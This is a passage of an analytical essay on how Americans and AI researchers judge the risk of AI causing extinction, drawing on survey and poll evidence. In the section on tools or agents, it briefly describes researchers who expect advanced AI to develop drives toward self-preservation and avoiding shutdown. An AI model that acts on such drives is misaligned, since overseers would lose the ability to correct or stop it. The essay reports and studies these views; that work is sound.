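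If the theory is right, trust should matter a great deal for AI, since so few people know much about it. Slovic argues in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* that distrust plays a central part in conflicts over risk, and that these conflicts do not come from public ignorance or irrationality. Better public education might therefore do little to settle the argument over AI.

The AIMS survey offers the best test. Bullock and colleagues measured perceived risk by combining responses to four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. They also measured trust in AI companies, governments and AI systems, and support for slowing AI development or banning its most advanced forms. People who trusted AI companies more tended to see less risk (a correlation of −0.39), as did people who trusted AI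 systems more (−0.43).

Trust also helped to predict support for slowing or banning AI. Age, gender, politics and similar characteristics explained only 6 to 8 percent of the variation in that support. Adding the trust measures raised this to between 20 and 28 percent, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46 percent. Once Bullock and colleagues included perceived risk, trust in companies no longer predicted support for bans. They suggest that trust in companies may matter mainly because people who trust a company such as OpenAI see less risk, and so have less reason to want a ban.

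The survey's figures would also fit the reverse explanation, that people who thought AI was dangerous came to distrust the companies that build it. The answers were all collected at one time, and Bullock and colleagues say they could not test what causes what. Some of the overlap may reflect a general like or dislike of AI that affects every answer. The survey also didn't test people's knowledge of AI, so it can't test the core of Siegrist and Cvetkovich's theory, that trust matters more to people who know less.

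People who trusted governments more were less likely to want AI slowed (correlation −0.28), but they also tended to trust AI companies and AI systems more. Among people with similar trust in companies and AI, those who trusted government more were slightly more likely to support slowing AI. The relationship was stronger when Bullock and colleagues used a broader measure that included whether governments have the power to regulate AI. This may mean that people support regulation when they think it can work, whether or not they trust the government in other ways.

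If people rely on others because they feel uninformed, as the theory holds, then daily users of AI may feel free to ignore both companies and outside experts, even though the Rutgers results suggest that these users know no more than everyone else.

### News, conversation and political leaders

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how a warning reaches people, which neither dread nor trust explains. It compares the process to a signal passing through a series of amplifiers. Scientists, public agencies, news media, campaign groups, friends and relatives all receive information about a danger, select and interpret some of it, and pass it on. Each can make the danger seem larger or smaller. People then act on what they have heard, and their reactions have further consequences, such as new laws or lost sales.

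Kasperson and colleagues' main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought it unlikely that anyone would die from the radiation released, yet the accident led to stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power. Public reaction can also be too weak. They cite smoking, driving without seat belts and radon gas in homes as serious, well-documented dangers that caused relatively little public concern.

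It seems plausible that public concern about AI could either grow or fade as warnings and news spread. Kasperson and colleagues expected people to pay more attention to a message from independent scientists or Nobel laureates than to an industry press release, and to find it more credible. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, fits that description. The heads of AI companies are an odder case, because they are warning about their own industry's products. An incident that kills nobody, like the Hugging Face break-in, could have effects far beyond its direct damage, as Three Mile Island did. But friends, journalists and politicians could also make a warning seem remote or silly as they pass it on.

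Because the framework allows for either outcome, almost any public reaction would fit it. Kasperson and colleagues called it "fledgling" and said it was not yet known whether a full theory could predict specific reactions. The framework is more useful for suggesting where to look for an explanation than for forecasting how people will respond to AI.

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that most people don't have settled opinions on most issues. They pick up arguments from politicians and commentators, reject those they recognise as coming from the other side, and answer pollsters with whatever comes to mind. People who follow politics closely hear more of these arguments and are better at recognising which side they come from. Zaller therefore predicted that attentive citizens would move with leaders when leaders agree, and that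 attentive supporters of each party would move apart when leaders disagree.

Zaller's account implies that partisan differences over AI should stay small until the parties take clear and opposing positions. In May 2024 Palm and colleagues found that party made no clear difference to either concern about AI or support for developing it. Rutgers found that Democrats and Republicans have since swapped places in their confidence that AI will act in the public interest, though majorities of both still want strict regulation. The reversal came after Donald Trump returned to the White House. This supports Zaller's account, but only weakly, because Rutgers didn't report whether the people who follow politics most closely had changed their minds the most.

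### Metaphors and films

People also make sense of AI by comparing it with things they already know. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans on the crowdsourcing site Prolific for the best metaphor for how AI works. They sorted the 11,790 usable answers into 20 main groups with the help of software. The most common were a tool and a brain, at 10 percent each, followed by a search engine at 9 percent and an assistant and a robot at 8 percent each. About 1 percent compared AI to a god, and 0.5 percent to a thief.

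Over the period, people more often compared AI to a teacher, friend or assistant, and less often to a computer or search engine. Cheng and colleagues used language models to score every answer, and found that the metaphors had become 34 percent more human-like and 41 percent warmer. The warmth scores may be unreliable, since the answers counted as warm included "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief".

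The metaphors people chose were somewhat related to how much they trusted AI. Demographics and use of AI explained 12 percent of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors raised this to 21 percent. People who thought of AI as a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who thought of it as a thief tended to trust it less. Again, it isn't clear which came first, since a person who already dislikes AI is likely to choose an unflattering comparison.

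This study also comes closest to measuring what films contribute. The robot group included people who mentioned the Terminator, the killer robot of the 1984 film and its sequels, but also people who meant only a machine that processes information, so explicit film references were probably well below 8 percent. The question may have missed some of fiction's influence, though, because it asked how AI works and not what it might do. Someone could describe ChatGPT as a search engine and still picture the Terminator when a pollster mentions extinction.

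Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that films such as *The Matrix* help people imagine losing control of AI but also make the idea sound like something from a blockbuster. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it. Showing that films change opinions would require comparing similar people who had and hadn't watched them, and Cheng and colleagues didn't ask what people had watched.

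### Why few people make extinction a priority

Far more Americans say that AI could end humanity than name it as a leading political issue. The pattern isn't only American. In June 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, and found that AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They blame three psychological barriers:

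- **Avoidance of death.** Reminders of death make people anxious, so they dismiss the message or cling to what they already believe. Psychologists call this terror management theory.
- **Poor intuition for exponential growth.** People underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic.
- **No link to one's own life.** People remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

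Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They believe that extinction risk is real and want to mobilise the public to demand regulation, so the paper is partly a campaign strategy. But they tell fellow campaigners to stop leading with extinction, which goes against their own side's habits.

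A survey in October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Jobs and children ranked highest overall, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was last or second-last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

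The test supports the claim that warning of extinction is a poor way to mobilise people, but it doesn't show why. Respondents may have rejected those messages because they avoid thinking about death, because the danger felt remote or because they didn't believe the warning. The method also only ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't show how many people any of them would persuade to act.

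Of the three barriers, the least convincing is that people avoid thinking about death. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research on cancer care and advertising but none on AI. Their own messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, although these must also have reminded people of death. In the Chapman survey, world war ranked just above AI's threat to politics among Americans' fears. People seem willing to give high priority to a deadly danger they find believable.

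Experiments have repeatedly shown that even highly educated people underestimate exponential growth. The idea that this affects their views of AI is more speculative, but it would help to explain why so few Americans in Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey expected extinction within ten years. Most Americans told AP-NORC in October 2026 that AI was developing too fast, so they don't appear to think that progress is slow, though they might still underestimate how much faster it could become. Trippenbach and colleagues offer no evidence that people who understand exponential growth better give AI a higher priority.

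The explanation with the most support is that people see no personal link to the risk. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 open letters, while searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, when the press reported on the suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots. But personal relevance is not enough to make an issue political. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat from AI to political action, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

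A simpler explanation, which follows from Zaller's account of how people answer polls, is that many of those who call extinction likely may never have thought about it until the pollster asked. It takes little effort to say "somewhat likely", and they may have forgotten the idea by the end of the survey, whereas they are reminded of the cost of living every time they shop. This would also explain why small changes in wording affect the results so much, and why some respondents call two barely compatible statements about AI likely. It can't account for everyone, since some people surely hold a firm belief and feel powerless to act on it. Pollsters could separate these groups by asking the same people again a few weeks later, because improvised answers would change more often than settled ones.

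## How close are public views to those of AI researchers?

AI researchers disagree about extinction risk far more than a reader of the open letters might think. Several surveys of researchers cover many countries, while most of the public polls available for comparison are American, so some differences between the two groups may come from nationality rather than expertise.

### How large researchers think the risk is

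The research group AI Impacts has polled authors of papers at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports predictions collected from 2,778 of them in October 2023. One question was about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, which is broader than extinction alone. Half of the respondents said 5 percent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

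AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The median estimate of the risk had doubled to 10 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. The mean was about 18 percent, because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. 51 percent of researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent at 25 percent or more. The commentator Richard Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter said 1 percent or less.

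The doubling may exaggerate how much opinion changed. People often answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when only a few respondents change their answers. In 2023 AI Impacts also randomly gave respondents one of three versions of the question, and every version produced a median of either 5 or 10 percent, according to the *FAQ* on its methods.

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for its fourth survey and received 2,052 responses, about 10 percent. After it removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 remained, and 1,489 of them answered the extinction question. Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a survey like this. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts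 replies that the results were consistent across different wordings, but this doesn't address Dietterich's objection, since the comparison includes only people who answered.

Even if everyone who ignored the survey invitation thought the risk was negligible, about 760 published researchers would still have put it at 10 percent or more.

AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few people from the frontier companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50 percent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10 percent or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.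 Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and many who agreed work on safety teams, so the interviews can't show what a typical employee believes.

Researchers' forecasts can also be inconsistent. In December 2024, the typical respondent thought there was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation, the typical date was 2098. The 56-year gap is hard to justify because an occupation is largely a collection of tasks, and AI Impacts says it is unclear why it is so large. People whose dates depend this much on the wording probably don't have a precise probability of extinction in mind either.

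### What researchers worry about most

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for University College London, asking them to name, in their own words, the one thing about AI that most worried them. Only 3 percent named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). Malicious use came first with 11 percent, followed by other misuse with 10 percent, misinformation with 9 percent and job losses with 7 percent.

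In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Ananya Karanam answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". This overstates the result, because each researcher could name only one worry. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent could still be more troubled by misinformation, which is already happening. Some who answered "malicious use" may have been thinking of an engineered pandemic.

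The question measured respondents' top worry, while AI Impacts measured how likely researchers think the worst outcome is, so the results are compatible. Similarly, far more American voters think extinction is likely than name AI as a top issue.

Both surveys of researchers are also old for this field. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that the London team collected its answers in summer 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Neither survey can show what researchers thought after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

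AI Impacts' respondents sounded more worried about autonomous AI when they could rate each danger separately. Of those surveyed in December 2024, 46 percent said that a powerful AI with badly chosen goals was a cause for substantial or extreme concern. They were still more worried about other things:

| Possible development over the next 30 years | Researchers with substantial or extreme concern |
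|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools such as engineered viruses; authoritarian regimes control their populations; inequality grows | 69–72% |
| A powerful AI has badly chosen goals | 46% |

A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed a wider range of experts. In late 2025, 272 of them took part in a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds, read each other's reasons and can revise their answers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel came from 37 countries and included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers.

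The panel considered 24 risks. For 18 of them, the average estimate was at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average was 21.5 percent.

These numbers are high partly because Saeri and colleagues set a low threshold for catastrophe. It included more than a million deaths (roughly 0.01 percent of humanity), financial losses above 100 billion dollars, or severe damage to something intangible like democracy. An expert could give a 20 percent chance of catastrophe in this sense and still think extinction almost impossible. Saeri and colleagues also warn that some experts may have focused on the harm that was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss.

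### Tools or agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) looked for the causes of the wide disagreement among researchers. He emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, and 111 answered, most of them academics. The respondents' beliefs tended to fall into two groups.

One group thinks of AI as a controllable tool. Its members tend to say that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can simply switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group thinks of advanced AI as an agent and expects it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The groups disagree mainly about whether AI systems will come to want things. Field's respondents were split on this question, with 51 percent agreeing that such drives will emerge in advanced systems and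 37 percent agreeing that future systems will be tools without goals.

Many respondents had never studied the arguments. 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, though it is basic to the case for worrying about loss of control. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. (The paper's abstract says that only 21 percent had heard of it, which can't be right if the other 37 percent knew at least a little about it.) The least concerned respondents knew the least about ideas like this one.

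Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better. But the link could also run the other way, because a researcher who finds the subject implausible has little reason to read about it. Safety researchers would also strengthen the link, since they know the terms and worry about the risk. Most of those in the sample came from Field's own fellowship programme in Cambridge. Still, experts in machine learning aren't necessarily experts in AI safety, and members of the public who defer to "AI experts" may be relying on people who have thought about extinction only a little more than they have themselves.

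### Claims on which researchers agree

AI researchers come closest to consensus on a modest claim, that catastrophic risks from AI are serious enough to deserve work. In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about these risks. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 72 percent wanted more safety research, and about three quarters put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 1 percent or more.

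People can agree that the risk deserves attention without giving a high estimate of it. In Field's survey, 43 percent also agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

AI researchers disagree about how large the risk is. The middle half of AI Impacts' respondents gave estimates from 1 to 25 percent, and Hanania concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". His conclusion is too strong if three quarters of researchers put the risk at 1 percent or more, which is far more than anyone would tolerate from an aeroplane. One of Hanania's readers argued in the comments that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for very similar policies. That is plausible for safety research, but less so for a ban on superintelligence, where people would weigh the danger against the benefits they expected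 to lose.

Forecasters disagree even more when a study seeks out opposing views. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project involving 22 experts and forecasters who disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all specialists, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events), gave 0.12 percent.

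A larger forecasting tournament found a similar divide. Specialists put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, and superforecasters put it at 1 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. It isn't obvious which group the public should follow. Specialists know more about the danger, but may have entered the field because they were already worried. Superforecasters have a better record, but nobody can have a record of predicting human extinction, and theirs comes from questions that resolve within a few years.

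Researchers also disagree on whether to slow down. AI Impacts asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. In December 2024, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace had grown from 5 percent but was still only 9 percent.

Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. With so few respondents, even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so a narrow majority in the survey could easily be a minority in the field. The survey also took place within weeks of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's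 essay, when researchers with strong views had the most reason to respond. The figure is weak evidence that most researchers want a slowdown, and it doesn't show a 20-point rise since 2024, because Cybernews and AI Impacts asked different questions of different people.

### Putting both groups on one scale

In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of American voters thought AI likely to cause human extinction, and the median researcher in 2023 gave it a probability of 5 percent. The first figure is a share of people and the second is a probability estimate, so they don't show that the public is five times as worried as researchers.

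A median estimate of 5 percent doesn't show how many researchers think extinction is likely. Suppose 27 out of 100 researchers put the chance at 60 percent and the other 73 put it at 5 percent. The median is then 5 percent, and 27 percent of the researchers think extinction is likely, the same share as in the poll of voters. The median would also be 5 percent if all 100 gave that answer, though none of them would think extinction is likely.

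A fair comparison counts the share of each group above the same probability. AI Impacts' latest survey provides this for researchers. The voters chose words and not numbers, so the comparison depends on what probability they meant by "likely":

| What voters meant by "likely" | Voters above that level | Researchers above that level | More worried group |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 percent | 27% | 51% | Researchers |
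| At least 25 percent | 27% | 26% | Neither |
| More than 50 percent | 27% | At most 26%, probably far fewer | Voters |

The table rests on the assumption that all voters meant the same thing by "likely", which they surely didn't. If they meant more probable than not, as in ordinary English, a larger share of the public than of AI researchers expects extinction. But if many voters used it for anything they found plausible, the researchers could be more worried.

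The surveys' wording and timing also affect the comparison. The researchers' question included permanent disempowerment. If it had covered only extinction, the public would probably have looked more worried by comparison. The researchers also answered about a year and a half before the voters.

### Surveys that put the same questions to both groups

It is better to ask both groups the same question, but the surveys that do so point in different directions.

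The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a panel of experts who regularly make forecasts about AI. The panel's 339 members work in industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute also collects forecasts from superforecasters and the general public.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public how likely AI was to cause an event by the end of 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Its paper, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, gives the typical answers as 62 percent for experts, 70 percent for superforecasters and only 35 percent for the public.

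The public's 35 percent estimate also helps interpret the extinction polls. Anything that kills everyone also kills 50 people, so someone who gives the smaller disaster a 35 percent chance can't consistently give extinction by 2050 a higher one. If the institute's public sample resembles the American electorate, many of the voters who call extinction likely must either have a later date in mind or be using "likely" loosely.

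One reason for the gap may be that the public expects AI to improve more slowly than experts do, and experts consider slower progress less dangerous. Portfolio reports that members of the public predicted less progress than experts did in 71 percent of the panel's forecasts. The experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow, and at 10 percent if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030.

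In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 American registered voters to judge the likelihood and impact of 18 possible harms from AI, from biased decisions to the collapse of civilisation. Voters rated both higher than the experts did, and the gap was larger for impact. Voters also thought existential risks were more likely than the experts did.

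For this study, Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 8,000 people who had published at one of three leading machine learning conferences, offering 50 dollars for ten minutes' work. Only 1.5 percent took part, so the sample may be unusual in unknown ways. The institute's panel also includes policy specialists, who may be more worried than people who build the systems. The two studies asked about different harms at different times. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they can't tell whether voters are too alarmed or experts too relaxed, and suggest that experts might have a motive to play down risks that their own work creates.

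In a paired survey by the Pew Research Center in 2025, 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of American adults, according to Portfolio. The researchers in the London survey were similarly hopeful. Tech Brew reports that 54 percent of them thought AI had more benefits than risks, while 9 percent thought the reverse.

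| Question | Measure | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI have a positive effect on the US over 20 years? (Pew, in Portfolio) | Share saying yes | 56% | 17% |
| Will AI cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050? (Forecasting Research Institute) | Typical probability | 62% | 35% |
| How much of Americans' working time will generative AI assist in 2030? (the institute's panel, in Portfolio) | Typical estimate | 18% | 10% |
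| Should technology companies manage the risks of advanced AI? (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | Share saying yes | About 15% | About 26% |

The experts in these surveys expect AI to do both more good and more harm than ordinary Americans do. Many of them can therefore be optimistic about AI while giving a higher probability of disaster than the public, which likes the technology less. Experts will seem less worried than the public in a poll that covers only whether people feel positive about AI, but more worried in one about the probability of a serious accident.

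### Which risks come first

The two groups are more alike in how they rank the risks. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' study, both voters and experts thought existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging if they happened. Extinction also came last in the ABC News poll of American adults.

False information was the most common serious concern among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, and election fakes topped the list of worries in Palm and colleagues' survey of Americans. Both groups may put false information first because they have already seen it.

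Researchers and the public both tend to worry more about people misusing AI than about AI causing harm by itself. About 70 percent of researchers surveyed by AI Impacts had serious concerns about dangerous groups getting powerful tools, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with the wrong goals. When Quinnipiac asked American adults to choose between the two dangers, more chose misuse by people. Voters may worry even more about misuse than experts do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that voters rated harms such as terrorist use of AI weapons as more likely and more damaging, relative to other risks, than experts did. They suggest this may be because terrorism is a vivid and emotive subject.

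Experts don't put misuse first on every measure. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what was most likely to cause a major disaster, and its forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower, about level with transport accidents. An infrastructure failure may involve neither a malicious person nor an AI with its own aims, so a question like Quinnipiac's, which offers only those two options, omits one of the causes the forecasters named most often.

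The Delphi panel was also divided, so it offers the public no clear order of priorities to adopt. When Saeri and colleagues asked each expert for their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 percent chose them. By comparison, 21.6 percent chose dangerous capabilities, a category that covers both misuse and loss of control.

Voters and researchers differ more on what to do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that voters were keener than experts to slow AI development and less keen to maintain or accelerate it. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks, though voters were more wary of national governments. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed split almost evenly between wanting faster, slower and unchanged progress, whereas most Americans told AP-NORC in October 2026 that AI was developing too fast. On speed, the average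 American seems closer to the people who signed the open letters than to the average researcher in these surveys.

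## Does public concern rise after experts issue warnings?

If Americans want AI slowed down because experts told them it was dangerous, their concern should have risen after the warnings. Testing this requires a poll question repeated in the same words, because a change of wording can shift results more than most news does. But Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that most surveys of opinion on AI cover only a single point in time.

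Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, an article on a Greek news site, reports that AI has entered Americans' ten greatest fears for the first time. But Chapman University only added questions specifically about AI to its annual survey in 2026, so nobody knows whether AI would have made the list a year earlier. Fear of a new world war did rise in the survey, from sixth place in 2025 to second, and one of the survey's leaders linked the rise to the conflict with Iran. This suggests that fears can rise quickly when events are alarming enough.

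### The jump of 2023

Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It rose to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed close to that since, at 51, 50 and 52 percent. From 2022 to 2023, the share who were equally concerned and excited fell by 10 percentage points, and the share who were mainly excited fell by 5.

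The timing of the rise in concern fits both the expert warnings and the spread of ChatGPT. The pause letter and the one-sentence extinction statement appeared in the first half of 2023, while ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched in late 2022, was spreading. Someone who had just seen a chatbot write a school essay could become more concerned about AI in daily life without ever hearing of Hinton or Bengio. An annual survey can't separate the effects of events a few months apart. The two causes are also hard to separate in principle, because newspapers would probably have given the letters far less space if their readers hadn't been trying ChatGPT.

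Stein-Perlman (2023), in *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, reports on a Monmouth University poll published on 15 February 2023, five weeks before the date on the pause letter. In that poll, 55 percent of Americans thought AI could eventually pose an existential threat, up from 44 percent in 2015, so most of the public already held this view before the first of the mass warnings. By then 60 percent had heard of products such as ChatGPT, but ChatGPT may have had little to do with the 11-point rise, which could have happened at any time in the eight years between the two polls. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good was 41 percent, about the same as in 2015, so people had become more likely to see AI as a possible existential threat without becoming more pessimistic about it overall.

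Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports another annual series, in which the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. About half of respondents choose a middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and having that option may make it easier for people to move in and out of the negative group. Neither series shows concern building as the warnings accumulated.

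### Repeated questions about extinction

Questions about daily life or overall harm are an indirect test, because most of the experts' warnings were about catastrophe. YouGov's question on extinction is a better one. It asks how concerned people are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth:

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | Expert warnings since the previous reading |
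|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | The pause letter, published days earlier |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | The extinction statement of 30 May; Hinton's departure from Google |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% | Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI |
| March 2025 | 37% | No mass statement |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% | No mass statement |

When YouGov (2023) repeated its April question in November 2023, after the extinction statement, slightly fewer people were concerned. The 3-point difference is about as large as the margin of error, so the safest conclusion is that concern did not rise. MarketingProfs reported that concern was down to 36 percent by the end of 2024. This 10-point drop is too large to be sampling error and is the clearest movement in the series.

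The decline doesn't prove that the warnings had no effect. YouGov took its first reading days after the pause letter, so it has no figure from before the letter. The letter might have pushed concern up to 46 percent before people gradually forgot about it. The extinction statement could also have caused a brief rise that was over by November. If so, the effect of a warning lasts for months at most.

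Concern about extinction rose again by 6 points in the spring of 2025, with no new joint warning to explain it. YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for a poll of this size, which means nearly 6 points for the difference between two polls, so the rise only just exceeds that margin. Other worries also grew between March and June. The share who were very concerned about misleading deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 percent, and concern about dependence on technology and concern about the loss of human creativity each rose by 5 points. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent by June. People seem to have become more negative about AI in general, and their fear of extinction rose along with their other worries.

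The next big warning was the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Before and after it, YouGov asked people to pick the words that described their feelings about advances in AI. In March 2025, 47 percent said they were concerned and 54 percent said they were cautious (YouGov, 2025). A year later, both figures were unchanged, and the share who felt sceptical had fallen from 44 to 38 percent (YouGov, 2026). The question doesn't mention extinction, but if the statement had alarmed many people, more should have called themselves concerned five months later.

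YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares the latest results on the extinction question, from September 2026, with those from 2023. Concern went from 42 to 61 percent among liberals and from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. If liberals are between a quarter and a third of adults, and moderates' concern didn't change, the increase among liberals alone would have raised the national figure by 5 or 6 points. This is the best evidence that fear of extinction has grown since the first warnings. But the comparison covers more than three years, and doesn't show whether liberals' concern rose gradually or in the few weeks around Coxon's resignation.

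### Before and after September 2026

The autumn of 2026 is a better test than 2023. The warnings came close together, and no product as novel as ChatGPT was released around the same time. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, most Americans said they had followed news of the companies' calls for a slowdown. If expert warnings can raise public concern, concern should have risen then.

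In the same poll, the share saying AI had a negative impact on society was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March, but only 3 points above August's 36 percent. If both polls had 1,277 respondents and were simple random samples, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.0375,

or just under 4 points. The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of nearly 7. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real rise of 3 points, Reuters/Ipsos would have needed about 4,000 people in each poll.

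Two other poll questions allow a comparison across September, and neither shows a clear increase in concern. In late September, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which Quinnipiac University Poll describes as little changed from March. The more important result comes from a larger Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, covered in CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. In that poll, 62 percent of registered voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025.

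| Question | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | Within the margin of error |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | "Little changed" |
| AI could risk the future of humankind (Reuters/Ipsos, in CNA) | August 2025 | 62% of voters, October 2026 | "Roughly the same" |
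| The US government should not use AI to choose targets for military strikes (Reuters/Ipsos, in CNA) | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, October 2026 | Up 8 points |

In the third row, it would be a mistake to infer a rise by comparing the 58 percent Quartz reported for August 2025 with the 62 percent for October 2026, because the first is the share of all adults and the second is the share of registered voters. At least part of the 4-point increase comes from that change of group.

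The October poll had 3,526 registered voters, enough to detect a change of about 3 points if the earlier poll was of similar size. Opposition to letting AI choose military targets grew over the same period, so Americans were still changing their minds about AI. The two polls were almost fourteen months apart, so comparing them would miss a fall in concern during the first year followed by a recovery in September. That seems unlikely, because Gallup found that opinion of AI worsened between 2025 and 2026.

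A person who thought in 2025 that AI "could" endanger humanity, and who now thinks it probably will, gives the same answer both times. The warnings might therefore have made worried people more worried without increasing their number. Quinnipiac's and Politico's September polls measured how strongly people felt, but neither question has earlier results for comparison. Nor does ABC's October figure on extinction or the Russian poll of early November that Komsomolskaya Pravda reported.

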